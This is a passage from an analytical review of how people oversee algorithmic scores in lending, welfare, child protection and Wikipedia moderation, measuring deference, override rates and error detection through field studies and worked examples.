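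Personal contact can also make decisions worse. When the officer and the borrower came from the same province, the officer's decision was worth about one percentage point less than on other loans. This result is more credible than most of the others because cases were assigned randomly, so whether a borrower got an officer from the same province was partly chance. The result suggests that a bank shouldn't accept "I know this borrower" as a sufficient reason for an override.

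Chen and colleagues treat loans to people who already owe money elsewhere as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the AI should be better at complicated cases and officers ought to know it. One officer did tell them that "we have better judgement than the model." But a borrower's other debts don't show what the officer thinks of the AI. Their second sign, a request for documents that the AI has already processed, is worse, because an officer who suspects that the software has misread a bank statement has to ask for the statement. This measure would count the check as a bias even when it was the only way to discover a wrong score. The association with lower profit was also no longer significant once the analysis included all the other circumstances.

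### Paying officers for loan quality

Until July 2024 the company had no formal system for evaluating these officers, which probably led them to concentrate on how many loans they approved. From 1 July it evaluated them on two equally weighted measures, the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. An officer who approved a loan against the AI's advice now had more to lose if the borrower defaulted.

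After the change, comments about family support were more strongly associated with profit, and the penalty for shared origins and remote areas was weaker. Chen and colleagues infer that officers used soft information better and showed less favouritism. The penalty grew for loans to people with other debts and for requests for documents, and they take this as a sign that officers relied less on the AI.

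The second finding may have another explanation, which is that officers whose pay depends on defaults became more cautious with indebted borrowers and gave them smaller loans. The profit calculation would count that caution as lost value if most of those borrowers repaid. The comparison measures the profit associated with each circumstance, not how often officers went against the AI, so it can't show whether they began to defer more or less.

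The study by Chen and colleagues also has no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, which could have reduced favouritism on its own. They excluded 6,791 loans on which some repayments were not yet due. These were probably more common in the second half of the year, so the loans that remain from those months may be unusually short.

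### Reasons that make overrides more selective

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, changed what loan evaluators saw, whereas the earlier remedies changed officers' discretion or pay. Their field experiment had four conditions, in which evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the improvement varied between conditions.

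In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about the experiment, Lu explains that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons changed which recommendations they rejected, but did not substantially change how often they disagreed with it. They were most likely to disagree, and to be right, when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation. For example, a model might recommend refusing an applicant but list her long record of on-time repayment as one of the main reasons.

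This improvement might not show up in an override log, because the override rate need not change. For example, evaluators might override 12 of 100 recommendations whether or not they see the reasons, but catch 8 of the algorithm's 10 errors with the reasons and only 4 without them.

Lu gives no such figures in the interview, so the real improvement may be much smaller. He says that the gains came from a small set of cases and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. He also says that evaluators refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more risky ones.

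A separate experiment at a large Asian microloan company suggests that explanations help only evaluators who have other information to compare them with. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators who had only extensive information or only explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. Evaluators who had both achieved a significantly lower default rate than the machine alone. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider the case and connect details they had overlooked.

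This could explain why effects were weaker in the laboratory experiments described earlier, where people had little information beyond the explanation. But the evaluators may have cut defaults partly by refusing more people who would have repaid. *1 + 1 > 2?* also reports smaller gender gaps and more accurate predictions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Deference to wrong credit scores

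Most of these studies measured whether loan officers' discretion helps the lender. They did not measure how many wrong scores officers caught, and evidence on that comes mainly from artificial tasks.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) is an early study in which lay people recruited online predicted whether borrowers would repay, with help from an algorithm. They did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm according to how well it performed. They had no experience of lending and no applicant to interview, so the result is little evidence of what a trained loan officer could notice.

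The European Commission's later experiment used 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking, who followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. This is discouraging for anyone who expects human review to remove bias, but the result covers hiring as well as lending, and bankers alone may have behaved differently. An overall rate can also hide some success at spotting discriminatory recommendations. Suppose two systems agree on 90 of 100 applicants and people follow 70% of those shared recommendations. If they also follow 70% of the fair system's other ten recommendations, but only half of the discriminatory system's, the overall rates are 70% and 68%. Only a large experiment could detect that difference, even though people rejected 50% of the discriminatory system's other ten recommendations and 30% of the fair system's.

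Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment with lending specialists doesn't settle the question either, because its overall accuracy figures are consistent with any error detection rate from 0% to 100%.

The Zhejiang records give a partial answer for professionals at work. The company counts a loan as in default if any payment is more than ten days late. By that definition, 2,977 of the 18,490 loans defaulted and 15,513 did not. The AI had advised against roughly 11,260 of the loans. Even if all the defaults were among these, about 8,280 of them, or 74%, avoided default. If a recommended refusal counts as wrong when the borrower avoids default, these officers rejected at least about 8,280 wrong recommendations.

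That standard favors the officers. A lender may sensibly refuse applicants with a 26% chance of default, and the officers' lower rates and longer terms may have helped some borrowers keep up. The number of wrong refusals that officers accepted is also unknown, because the company kept no record of them. If officers followed another 10,000 recommended refusals and half of those applicants would have avoided default, the officers caught 62% of the wrong refusals. With 50,000 refusals and the same proportion, the figure is 25%.

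Chen and colleagues learned from the company that officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the AI would accept, so they stop few wrong approvals altogether. They may still protect the lender by reducing the amount. The company could test this with its existing data, because it knows what happened to nearly everyone the AI recommended approving. If officers cut the recommended amount for 40% of the borrowers who later defaulted and for 15% of those who didn't, they were noticing something that the AI had missed. If they cut it equally often for both groups, their interviews were not helping them to recognise wrong approvals.

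## Public benefits and child protection

Lenders eventually learn whether their borrowers repay, but welfare offices seldom learn how a person would have fared with different help. Researchers have therefore often measured how closely welfare staff follow a score, but this is a poor measure of how much the score influences them. Polish job centres accepted almost every automated result, while Swiss caseworkers chose the recommended programme for about one client in eight. Only the Swiss study makes it possible to estimate how much the recommendation changed staff decisions.

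### Polish job centres and the 0.58% override rate

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of training and subsidies. Those in the third profile, about one in three people, were shut out of most programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain that the program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then change the profile but had to type a reason, and the software warned that it recorded every change.

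Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because there were about 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014, so 0.58% comes to an average of one or two changes per counsellor. Later research put the share of profiles changed higher, but still below 4%.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives two reasons why staff so rarely changed a profile. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail (the average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014), and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. These are the effort and blame explanations for deference. Staff also had to type a reason only when they disagreed with the profile, which further discouraged changes.

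But the counsellors may have deferred much less than the 0.58% suggests, because they also controlled most of the answers. For example, the program listed 22 reasons why a person had difficulty finding work, but not homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she entered "too much competition" for a homeless client if she thought the main obstacle was his lack of an address. Other clients said they would move abroad for work if it paid enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as being ready to move.

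Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that Polish counsellors worked around a profiling program without openly correcting it, but nobody knows how often. Like the loan officers who distorted the figures they entered into a scoring model, these counsellors could disagree without the records showing it. Suppose a counsellor disagrees with the program's profile for 10 of 100 clients. For nine of them, she changes an answer to get the profile she wants, and for one she uses the official override. The records will show 99% agreement, although she rejected the program's original result ten times.

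It is also unclear what would make a profile wrong, because the ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. It designed the formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and later adjusted it to aim for 15%, 70% and 15%. The ministry expected this adjustment to affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people, although nothing about those people had changed. To calculate an error detection rate, a researcher would first have to decide what the profiles should measure.

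AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment, and some staff adjusted the result to suit the unemployed person. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on staff oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If this account is right, training counsellors to be more sceptical would have achieved little in an office that gave them five minutes per client and questioned their overrides.

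### Swiss caseworkers and an unseen recommendation

In a 2005 Swiss experiment described in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009), Behncke, Frölich and Lechner made the comparison that was missing in Poland. They randomly gave 146 of the regular caseworkers in a group of employment offices access to a website with predictions for each of their clients, and left the other 137 without it. For every type of programme, the website predicted how many months of stable work the client would have over the next year if he started now. For one client, it might predict 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course.

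The researchers calculated the same predictions for clients of caseworkers without access but kept them hidden, so they could count how often those caseworkers chose the recommended option without seeing it. Within 90 days, caseworkers with access had chosen the option with the highest prediction for 12% of their clients, the same share as caseworkers without access. Under a looser definition that counted any option in the statistically best group, the share was 29% for both sets of caseworkers.

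Agreement was 12% and deference was about zero. In Poland, counsellors agreed with the program in more than 99% of cases, but their deference is unknown because nobody recorded which profiles they would have chosen without it.

One explanation for the Swiss result is that caseworkers hardly used the website. They viewed the predictions for only 37% of clients, and 15% of the caseworkers with access never viewed any. But Behncke and colleagues also estimated the effect on clients whose predictions a caseworker had viewed, and it was close to zero in most comparisons. The published 12% figures are rounded, so the unrounded figures could differ by up to one percentage point. Dividing one point by 37% gives an effect of less than three points for clients whose predictions were viewed, before allowing for sampling error.

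These caseworkers were also relatively willing, since the researchers had excluded anyone who refused to take part before making the random draw. The researchers suggest that the system had no effect because caseworkers were overconfident in their own judgement or feared losing their discretion if the government adopted it nationwide.

The caseworkers may also have wanted outcomes other than the one the website predicted. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve their personal situation, and 25% said it was a rapid return to work. A caseworker might believe that a course would delay a client's next job and still send him on it because he was isolated at home. Swiss law gives priority to rapid re-employment, so the government could fairly object to that choice, but it would not be evidence that the caseworker distrusted the prediction.

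There is some reason to think the predictions would have helped, because earlier Swiss studies found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than random allocation. The trial couldn't test whether the website did better, because the website barely changed caseworkers' choices. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers to follow the predictions in future pilots. Such pilots could show whether the recommended programmes get people into work, but they would no longer measure deference, since caseworkers might follow a recommendation they thought was wrong to earn the bonus.

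Interviews with public employees fit the Swiss result better than the common fear that reviewers simply approve what an algorithm recommends. In *From satisficing to artificing*, employees who dealt directly with the public most often described combining an algorithmic tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common approach, and deferring to it was rare. But a Polish counsellor who accepted nearly every profile could truthfully have said she used her judgement, because she used it when filling in the answers. People also can't reliably report influences they don't notice.

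### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Staff who resist a score on average may still follow it too readily when it concerns some people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype about a person's group. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports their experiments in the Netherlands, which tested for both selective adherence and automation bias.

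In the test for automation bias, participants saw the same prediction, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Other information gave them a reason to doubt it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was attributed to an algorithm. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but like the Greek marking experiment, it tests only the effect of the label.

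In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. When the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, this pattern did not reappear. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually careful with cases involving ethnic minorities. Professional training could also explain the difference, or the earlier result could have been due to chance. The experiments do not establish selective adherence among benefits staff, but it is worth testing for in a benefits office.

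An overall rate of agreement would not show whether staff defer to the model more often for one group of claimants than for another. Suppose staff follow 70% of recommendations to refuse a claim, and a quarter of those claimants belong to a minority. Staff might follow 70% for everyone, or 85% for minority claimants and 65% for the rest. To check, an office should compare the groups' rates separately for right and wrong recommendations, because a model may also make more mistakes about one group.

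### Fraud flags in the Netherlands and Britain

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated families as fraudsters. It used a risk model to choose applications for manual checks, and the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the selected applications, but their oversight did not prevent the harm. This does not prove that they deferred to the model, though they may have, because a model that chooses which applications are checked can cause discrimination even if reviewers ignore it.

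Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 5% of the families in each group have made a mistake on their forms. A model sends 40% of one group and 10% of the other to be checked, and within each group it selects no better than chance. The officials find every mistake in the files they receive and never accuse anyone who filled in the forms correctly:

| | Families checked | Mistakes found | Correct forms checked |
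|---|---|---|---|
| Group the model treats as risky | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Other group | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

Families in the first group are four times as likely to be caught, although they are no more likely to have made a mistake. If the rules require families to repay a whole year's benefit for a missing signature, 200 of these families face financial ruin, compared with 50 of the others. The officials in this example make no errors, so to prevent the harm the authority would have to change how it selects families or how it treats those who make mistakes.

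The public figures on the British model for Universal Credit advances also don't show how often agents agreed with its flags. DWP counted about 7,000 flagged requests that agents rejected, but the figures don't include the total number flagged. Agents agreed with about 88% of the flags if the model flagged 8,000 requests, but only about 10% if it flagged 70,000.

To measure the flag's influence, the department would have to mix flagged requests with others chosen at random and not tell agents which were which. Hiding the flag would not be enough if agents received only requests above the threshold, because they would know that the model had flagged them all.

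Suppose a benefits office tests 1,000 flagged requests in this way. Agents review half of them knowing about the flag. The other half reach agents in a mixed queue with no flag on display. A separate team later checks every document without seeing the flag or the agents' decisions, and finds 100 fraudulent requests and 400 honest ones in each half:

| | Fraudulent requests refused | Honest requests refused |
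|---|---|---|
| Agents know about the flag | 90 of 100 | 60 of 400 |
| Agents do not know | 75 of 100 | 35 of 400 |

Knowing about the flag raises the agents' refusal rate from 22% to 30%, so deference adds eight percentage points. Agents who know about the flag stop 15 more fraudulent requests but also refuse 25 more honest ones. They reject 340 of the flag's 400 wrong recommendations, an error detection rate of 85%. Because documents are checked separately, the office does not count the 25 mistaken refusals as caught fraud.

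The field trials that randomised access to a score took place in employment services and child protection, not in decisions about whether to pay a claim. This is the main gap in the evidence on benefits. An office could run the test above without withholding anyone's money for longer than an ordinary check takes, so the gap is due less to ethical concerns than to unwillingness to run the test.

### How child protection differs

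Child protection has supplied the strongest field evidence from any part of the welfare state, but its decisions differ from benefits decisions. A family reported for abuse hasn't applied for anything and may never learn of the report, whereas a person claiming a benefit can usually send documents to support the claim. Staff have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and they usually can't check whether the allegation is true.

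The score also measures something different from what staff must decide. The Colorado scores described below, like the score in the morning and afternoon study, predict placement in foster care within two years and leave out the new allegation. State law requires staff to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a score of 1. They should not investigate a family with a score of 20 if the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

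### What Colorado caseworkers said about the score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in which Douglas County teams made these decisions about 207 reports. A randomly chosen subset of the reports went to teams that could see a score from 1 to 20. Those teams discussed the family's history and the allegation, reached a provisional view, and only then looked up the score, a sequence much like the judge-advisor method but with real families.

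The researchers found only two reports for which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to take no action on an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a child already had an open case, and the team saw no need for another. A score of 20 led one member to say somebody should talk to the family, and the team contacted the colleagues handling the open case.

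Scores in the middle of the scale had no such effect. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought middling scores were useless. That is reasonable if a team wants the score to help it choose between two options. But the middle of the scale is well below the middle of the range of risk. In the Colorado county studied by *Better Together?*, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care and a score of 20 meant 48%. That rise of 34 percentage points over the top five steps was more than twice the rise over all the steps below them. The screens in both counties displayed these percentages, but teams discussed only the score.

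When a score differed from their own view, caseworkers usually explained why the tool was mistaken. They said it gave too much weight to old reports or to a parent's drinking, or that it had no data on help a family was already receiving. One team took no action on a report with a score of 19 because investigators had already dealt with the concerns behind it. Such explanations may well be correct, since the tool leaves out the current allegation. But the researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its own view. If a team overlooks a danger and the score is also too low, the team will be reassured by the match and won't look again.

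Blame also came up in the discussions, and one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score". Few decisions changed, so this worry apparently didn't make teams follow the score routinely. The teams also knew that researchers were recording them, which might have made them keener to show independent judgement.

Eiermann and colleagues support the transcript evidence with a regression, which found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate. This result gives limited support because the estimate is imprecise. The estimated change in the log odds of investigation for each extra point was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the 95% interval runs from odds about 85% lower to odds three times as high. The two changed decisions are better evidence that deference was rare, because the transcripts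 show what each team thought before it saw the score.

The tool can still do good or harm even though it led to only two changes. Both gave more attention to a child whom the team had been ready to pass over. Eiermann and colleagues note that in the full trial in Douglas County, teams were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases when they had a score. If staff act on high scores but never hold back because of low ones, the tool will add investigations, including some of families who don't need one.

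### Fewer injuries without more investigations

*Better Together?* reports a trial that Grimon and Mills ran in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomised whether teams could see a score for each reported household, and a household kept its original assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams could consult the score after they heard the allegation, and did so in at least 73% of decisions.

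Access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation or lead teams to investigate more of the children with high scores. Yet children whose teams had access to the score were 6 percentage points less likely to go to hospital with an injury, a relative fall of 29%. A broader index of harm, which included abuse and neglect recorded by doctors, fell by 0.06 standard deviations.

The use of hospital records to measure outcomes is a strength of the study. The records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, which avoids the missing outcomes that are a problem in most research on child protection. They also cover the whole state, so children stayed in the data if their families moved to another county. Hospital visits are an imperfect sign of abuse because children are also hurt in accidents, but accidents should be equally common in both groups.

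The injury result also warrants caution because it comes from the 3,431 children referred in the first year of the trial, a restriction the researchers had not planned in advance. They disclose the change, explain that later referrals left too little time for injuries to appear before the county gave all teams access to the scores, and report that the main results hold in the full sample. Another reason for caution is that the trial belonged to a research programme led in part by the tool's developer.

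It is harder to explain how the score could have prevented so many injuries. Grimon and Mills think that teams made better choices about which families to investigate. Teams investigated about 30% of referrals. If they kept that rate and only changed which children they investigated, they would have had to switch at least 6 investigations for every 100 children referred to produce a fall of 6 percentage points. That is a fifth of all investigations, even if each switch kept one more child out of hospital. If only one in four did, teams would have had to switch 24 of the 30.

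This arithmetic assumes each child had one referral. Many had several during the trial, which gave teams more chances to choose better, so a 29% fall is not impossible. But it would require a large change in whom teams investigated and very effective investigations. The true effect is probably smaller, though even a much smaller reduction in injuries would justify the cost of displaying a score.

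### Using a score without following it

If the score did reduce injuries, it did so without teams investigating more of the children it rated as high-risk. Grimon and Mills propose that the score helped by making the other information easier to judge. Staff normally have to search through years of records while they discuss a new allegation. A score summarises those records, which leaves more time and attention for what the caller said.

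They express this in a simple model. A child has a true risk *r*, and staff form an impression *m* of it that includes some random error. Their best estimate is a weighted average of that impression and the average risk of all reported children:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression

The weight γ measures how reliable the impression is. It equals the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Staff who know their impressions are unreliable should keep their estimates close to the average.

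Suppose the average risk is 20 on some scale, and the variances of true risk and of the error are both 100. Then γ is 0.5, and a child whose report gives an impression of 40 gets an estimate of 30. If the score helps staff read the report more carefully, the variance of the error might fall to 25, which raises γ to 0.8 and the estimate to 36. A team that investigates when the estimate is above 35 would now visit this child. The mean squared error of its estimates would fall from 50 to 20.

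That calculation does not use the value of the score. If the child's score were 3, the team would have decided against the score, yet made a better decision because it had the score. A researcher who measured only agreement would record this as evidence that the team ignored the tool.

That the score reduces error is an assumption of the model, not a result. The evidence for it comes from notes that teams typed during their discussions. With a score available, teams paid more attention to every child on the referral, which adult had custody, and new elements of the allegation. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, as one would expect if the score saved effort that staff could use elsewhere.

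Anticipation is an unlikely explanation here, though it was important in the Colombian lending trial. Teams in both groups followed the same routine and looked up each referral in the tool, which then displayed or withheld the scores. They therefore had little reason to prepare differently for the families whose scores they would see. However, they could reconsider the allegation after seeing a score, including one they thought was wrong. A team that has to explain a score of 17 for a family it considers safe will probably go back over the facts.

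Other trials suggest that better outcomes may come about in different ways. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. The score went to supervisors, who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access increased foster-care placements and services for children with the highest predicted risk and made little difference for the others. Unlike the teams in Colorado, these supervisors shifted their decisions towards the score, at least when it was high.

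The Northampton trial also found fewer subsequent reports of maltreatment. This is encouraging, but later reports are a less independent measure than hospital visits. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents who were reported, so some reports will stop even if the placement was unnecessary. Foster care also harms some children, and a count of later reports may miss that harm. The increase in placements is good evidence that the score influenced decisions, but weaker evidence that it improved them.

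The comparison of morning and afternoon sessions in another western county adds little certainty, because the sessions handled different cases. Together with the two Colorado trials, it still suggests that child protection teams are unlikely to defer to the score entirely, since doing so would have produced much larger shifts than any of these studies found.

### Whether staff reduce racial disparities

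When staff depart from a score, they may also change how an agency treats different groups. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions at the Allegheny hotline. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 points if the tool had decided alone. In interviews, staff said they looked at each family's situation as a whole and compensated for weaknesses they saw in the tool.

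The comparison shows that human discretion produced a smaller gap than the tool would have, but not that staff with the tool did better than staff without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who compared Black children with all others, found the same 9-point gap before and after the tool was introduced. Staff may have deliberately corrected for the tool's tendencies, as they said in interviews, or they may have worked much as they did before. A smaller gap is also not always fairer to the children, since fairness depends on whether the agency missed children who needed protection.

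The Colorado trial compared decisions made with and without a score. According to Grimon and Mills, access to the score halved the disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income. It also lowered the investigation rate for Black children with low scores to about that of other low-scoring children. But only about 170 of the 4,681 children in the trial (3.6%) were recorded as Black, and race was missing for 29%. After dividing those 170 by trial group and score, each comparison rests on a few dozen children. The results for race can't yet support a general claim that scores reduce racial disparities, but they are a reason to repeat the trial in a more diverse county.

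In a partial check from Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. That is reassuring, but it is a more modest finding than a reduction by half.

### Whether the benefit carries over to claims

A fraud score may not help a benefits agent in the way that a risk score may have helped the Colorado teams. Those teams had about six members, who read the allegation aloud and had to reach a unanimous decision. The score summarised records they would otherwise have had to search, and they already knew the most important fact in the case, which the score left out. A benefits agent works from a flag that may not summarise anything she needs to read. If she doesn't know why the model flagged a claim, she can't tell whether the documents in front of her already resolve the issue that triggered the flag.

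The time reviewers have for each case also matters. A Douglas County team spent about 12 minutes on an average report, and several people shared the work. In Poland in 2015, 69% of profiling interviews took four minutes or less, and one counsellor had to ask the questions, interpret the answers and decide whether to accept the result. A score that saves a few minutes of searching is useful only if the office lets staff spend them on the case. If managers instead assign more claims to each agent, agents may give each one less attention than before.

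Some benefits decisions resemble the work of the Colorado teams. A caseworker who assesses a disability claim may have to read years of medical letters and judge how the claimant manages now. A good summary of the letters could leave her more time for the interview. A trial could test this by showing a score for a random half of claims and having a separate panel, with all the evidence but no score, decide what each claimant was entitled to. The panel's decisions would also show whether caseworkers caught wrong scores. Hospital records could not show this in Colorado because investigations may themselves have prevented injuries.

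## Content moderation

A benefits office can hold a claim while an agent checks the documents, but a large platform receives far more posts than people could read. Software therefore selects most of what moderators see, and a score can determine what happens to a post before anyone has reviewed it.

### From upload to appeal

Suppose a platform's classifier estimates the probability that each new post breaks the rules. Software removes posts above 98% at once, sends posts between 70% and 98% to moderators, and leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. Real platforms generally let software act alone only in the clearest cases. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) gives the example of PhotoDNA, which many platforms use to find and remove images of child abuse. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the professional association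 TSPA, suggests that AI may detect nudity well but have more trouble with some kinds of hate speech.

The woman's screenshot of a racist threat scored 93%, so under these rules it goes to a moderator. The score may also place it in the queue ahead of a post that scored 72%, which could wait for days. If the moderator removes her post and she appeals, a second moderator looks at it.

If the classifier had been unable to read text in images, her post would have stayed up, and no moderator would have had the chance to make a mistake. So the score matters in two ways. It selects the posts that moderators review, and it may sway their judgement once they are looking. Only the second effect is deference, but both change how many posts come down:

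share removed = share reviewed × share of reviewed posts that moderators remove

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 similar posts, moderators working without flags see only the 200 that users report and remove 80 of them (40%). With flags, they see 800 and remove 400 (50%), an increase of 320. If they had still removed 40% of what they saw, the increase would have been 240, so 240 of the extra removals come from queueing and the other 80 from harsher judgement. This assumes that the 600 newly reviewed posts are as bad as the ones users reported. If they are milder, moderators applying their original standard would have removed fewer of them, and harsher judgement accounts for more than 80 of the extra removals.

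Platforms often publish the share of removed posts that their software found before any user complained. A reader can't tell from a rise in that share whether moderators are following the software's flags more readily, because the share also rises when the software sends them more posts.

### Wikipedia edits just above and just below a flag

The most detailed field evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers moderate mostly by undoing, or reverting, each other's edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A model called ORES estimated the probability that each edit was damaging, and a tool called RCFilters flagged edits above certain cutoffs in yellow ("maybe damaging"), orange ("likely damaging") or red ("very likely damaging"). The yellow cutoff caught more of the damaging edits than the red one but also flagged more good edits.

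The cutoffs differed between languages and changed over time, so the researchers worked out which ones applied to each edit. They then compared edits whose scores fell within 0.03 of a cutoff, using the threshold design described earlier. An edit counted as reverted if another person undid it within 48 hours. For English Wikipedia, the model's estimates were:

| Flag | Reverted just below the cutoff | Reverted just above the cutoff | Approximate rise |
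|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | 12 points |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | 22 points |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% | 7 points |

These effects are very large for a coloured dot, and much larger than any in the child protection trials. The yellow result is surprising because the page hides yellow flags unless a user turns them on. Perhaps the volunteers who do most of the reverting had turned them on. The red result is the least reliable, since TeBlunthuis and colleagues know of bots on some editions that automatically revert edits above that cutoff.

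The 22-point gap could arise because volunteers defer to the flag or because they look at more of the flagged edits. Suppose they look at 53% of the edits just below the orange cutoff and all of those just above it, and revert 47% of the edits they look at. They would revert 25% of the unflagged edits and 47% of the flagged ones, which matches the table, even though the flag never changed their opinion of an edit. The table would look the same if they looked at every edit and the flag made them almost twice as likely to revert it. The data can't separate these two explanations because they record who reverted each edit but not who looked at it.

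Volunteers also have limited time. If flags drew them away from edits just below the cutoff, part of the 22-point gap comes from fewer reverts of those edits. The researchers tried to compare total reverts before and after the scores were introduced, but the rates fluctuated too much for them to see an overall change.

### Different effects for different editors

Wikipedia allows people to edit without an account, and the list of recent changes shows who has one. It also shows whether a registered editor has created a user page, which most committed editors do early on. Moderators may treat the lack of either as a warning sign. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of flags separately for each group:

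| Flag and editor | Reverted just below the cutoff | Reverted just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging, registered without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging, registered with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

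At the orange cutoff, the gap between unregistered and registered editors shrank from 18 points to about 6, probably because volunteers already watched unregistered editors closely and gave registered ones the benefit of the doubt until a flag appeared. At the red cutoff, the flag instead had a somewhat stronger effect on unregistered editors.

At the yellow cutoff, the gap between editors without a user page and those with one grew from under 2 points to almost 11. The researchers found no clear difference at the other two cutoffs, where very few edits came from people with user pages. They suggest that moderators may never have been especially suspicious of editors without pages, or that a flag can replace one social cue and reinforce another.

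Equal revert rates would not prove equal treatment either. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that ORES was biased against unregistered editors, overestimating how damaging their edits were. Among edits with the same score, those by unregistered editors should therefore be less damaging, and fair moderators would revert them less often. In the table, moderators revert them more often at both cutoffs, even with the flag.

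### Whether the flags led to wrongful reverts

TeBlunthuis and colleagues count a revert as controversial if a third person undoes it, and use this measure in place of an expert panel's judgment of which edits were damaging. Among reverts of unregistered editors' work, the controversial share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange cutoff and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. They take this as evidence that flags lowered the rate at which moderators revert good edits.

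Reverts of unregistered editors' edits are slightly less likely to be controversial just above the orange cutoff than just below it, but these editors face more controversial reverts because moderators revert more of their edits. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors, moderators revert about 335 just below the cutoff and about 502 just above it. The controversial shares are 3.08% and 2.81%, or about 10 and 14 reverts. At the red cutoff, the number of controversial reverts per 1,000 edits hardly changes, from about 24 just below to about 23 just above. This assumes that the overall revert rates apply to unregistered editors, who made 94% of the edits there.

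Controversial reverts are also a weak measure of error. A revert counts as controversial only if someone notices it and cares enough to undo it, and that person may have seen the flag too. If the flag made third parties less willing to restore an edit, the share of controversial reverts would fall even if the reverts were no better.

### From volunteers to paid moderators

Wikipedia volunteers pick edits from a list, so a flag can affect which edits they review. Paid moderators usually have to decide on the next post in the queue, which software has selected for them. Nobody knows how much of the effect measured on Wikipedia comes from flags changing the reviewers' decisions rather than directing their attention. The effect on decisions could be larger among paid moderators, who have less time for each decision and less freedom to skip a difficult one, or smaller if they know the written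 rules better than the average volunteer.

The method is easier to apply to other platforms than the numerical results are. Any platform that queues posts above a cutoff can compare posts on either side of it. The warning about fairness also applies more widely, because two edits of almost the same quality had very different chances of surviving depending on which side of an arbitrary cutoff they fell. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point to Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which sorts edits by their estimated probability of vandalism and so directs reviewers' attention without a sudden jump at a cutoff.

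### Toxicity labels that are often wrong

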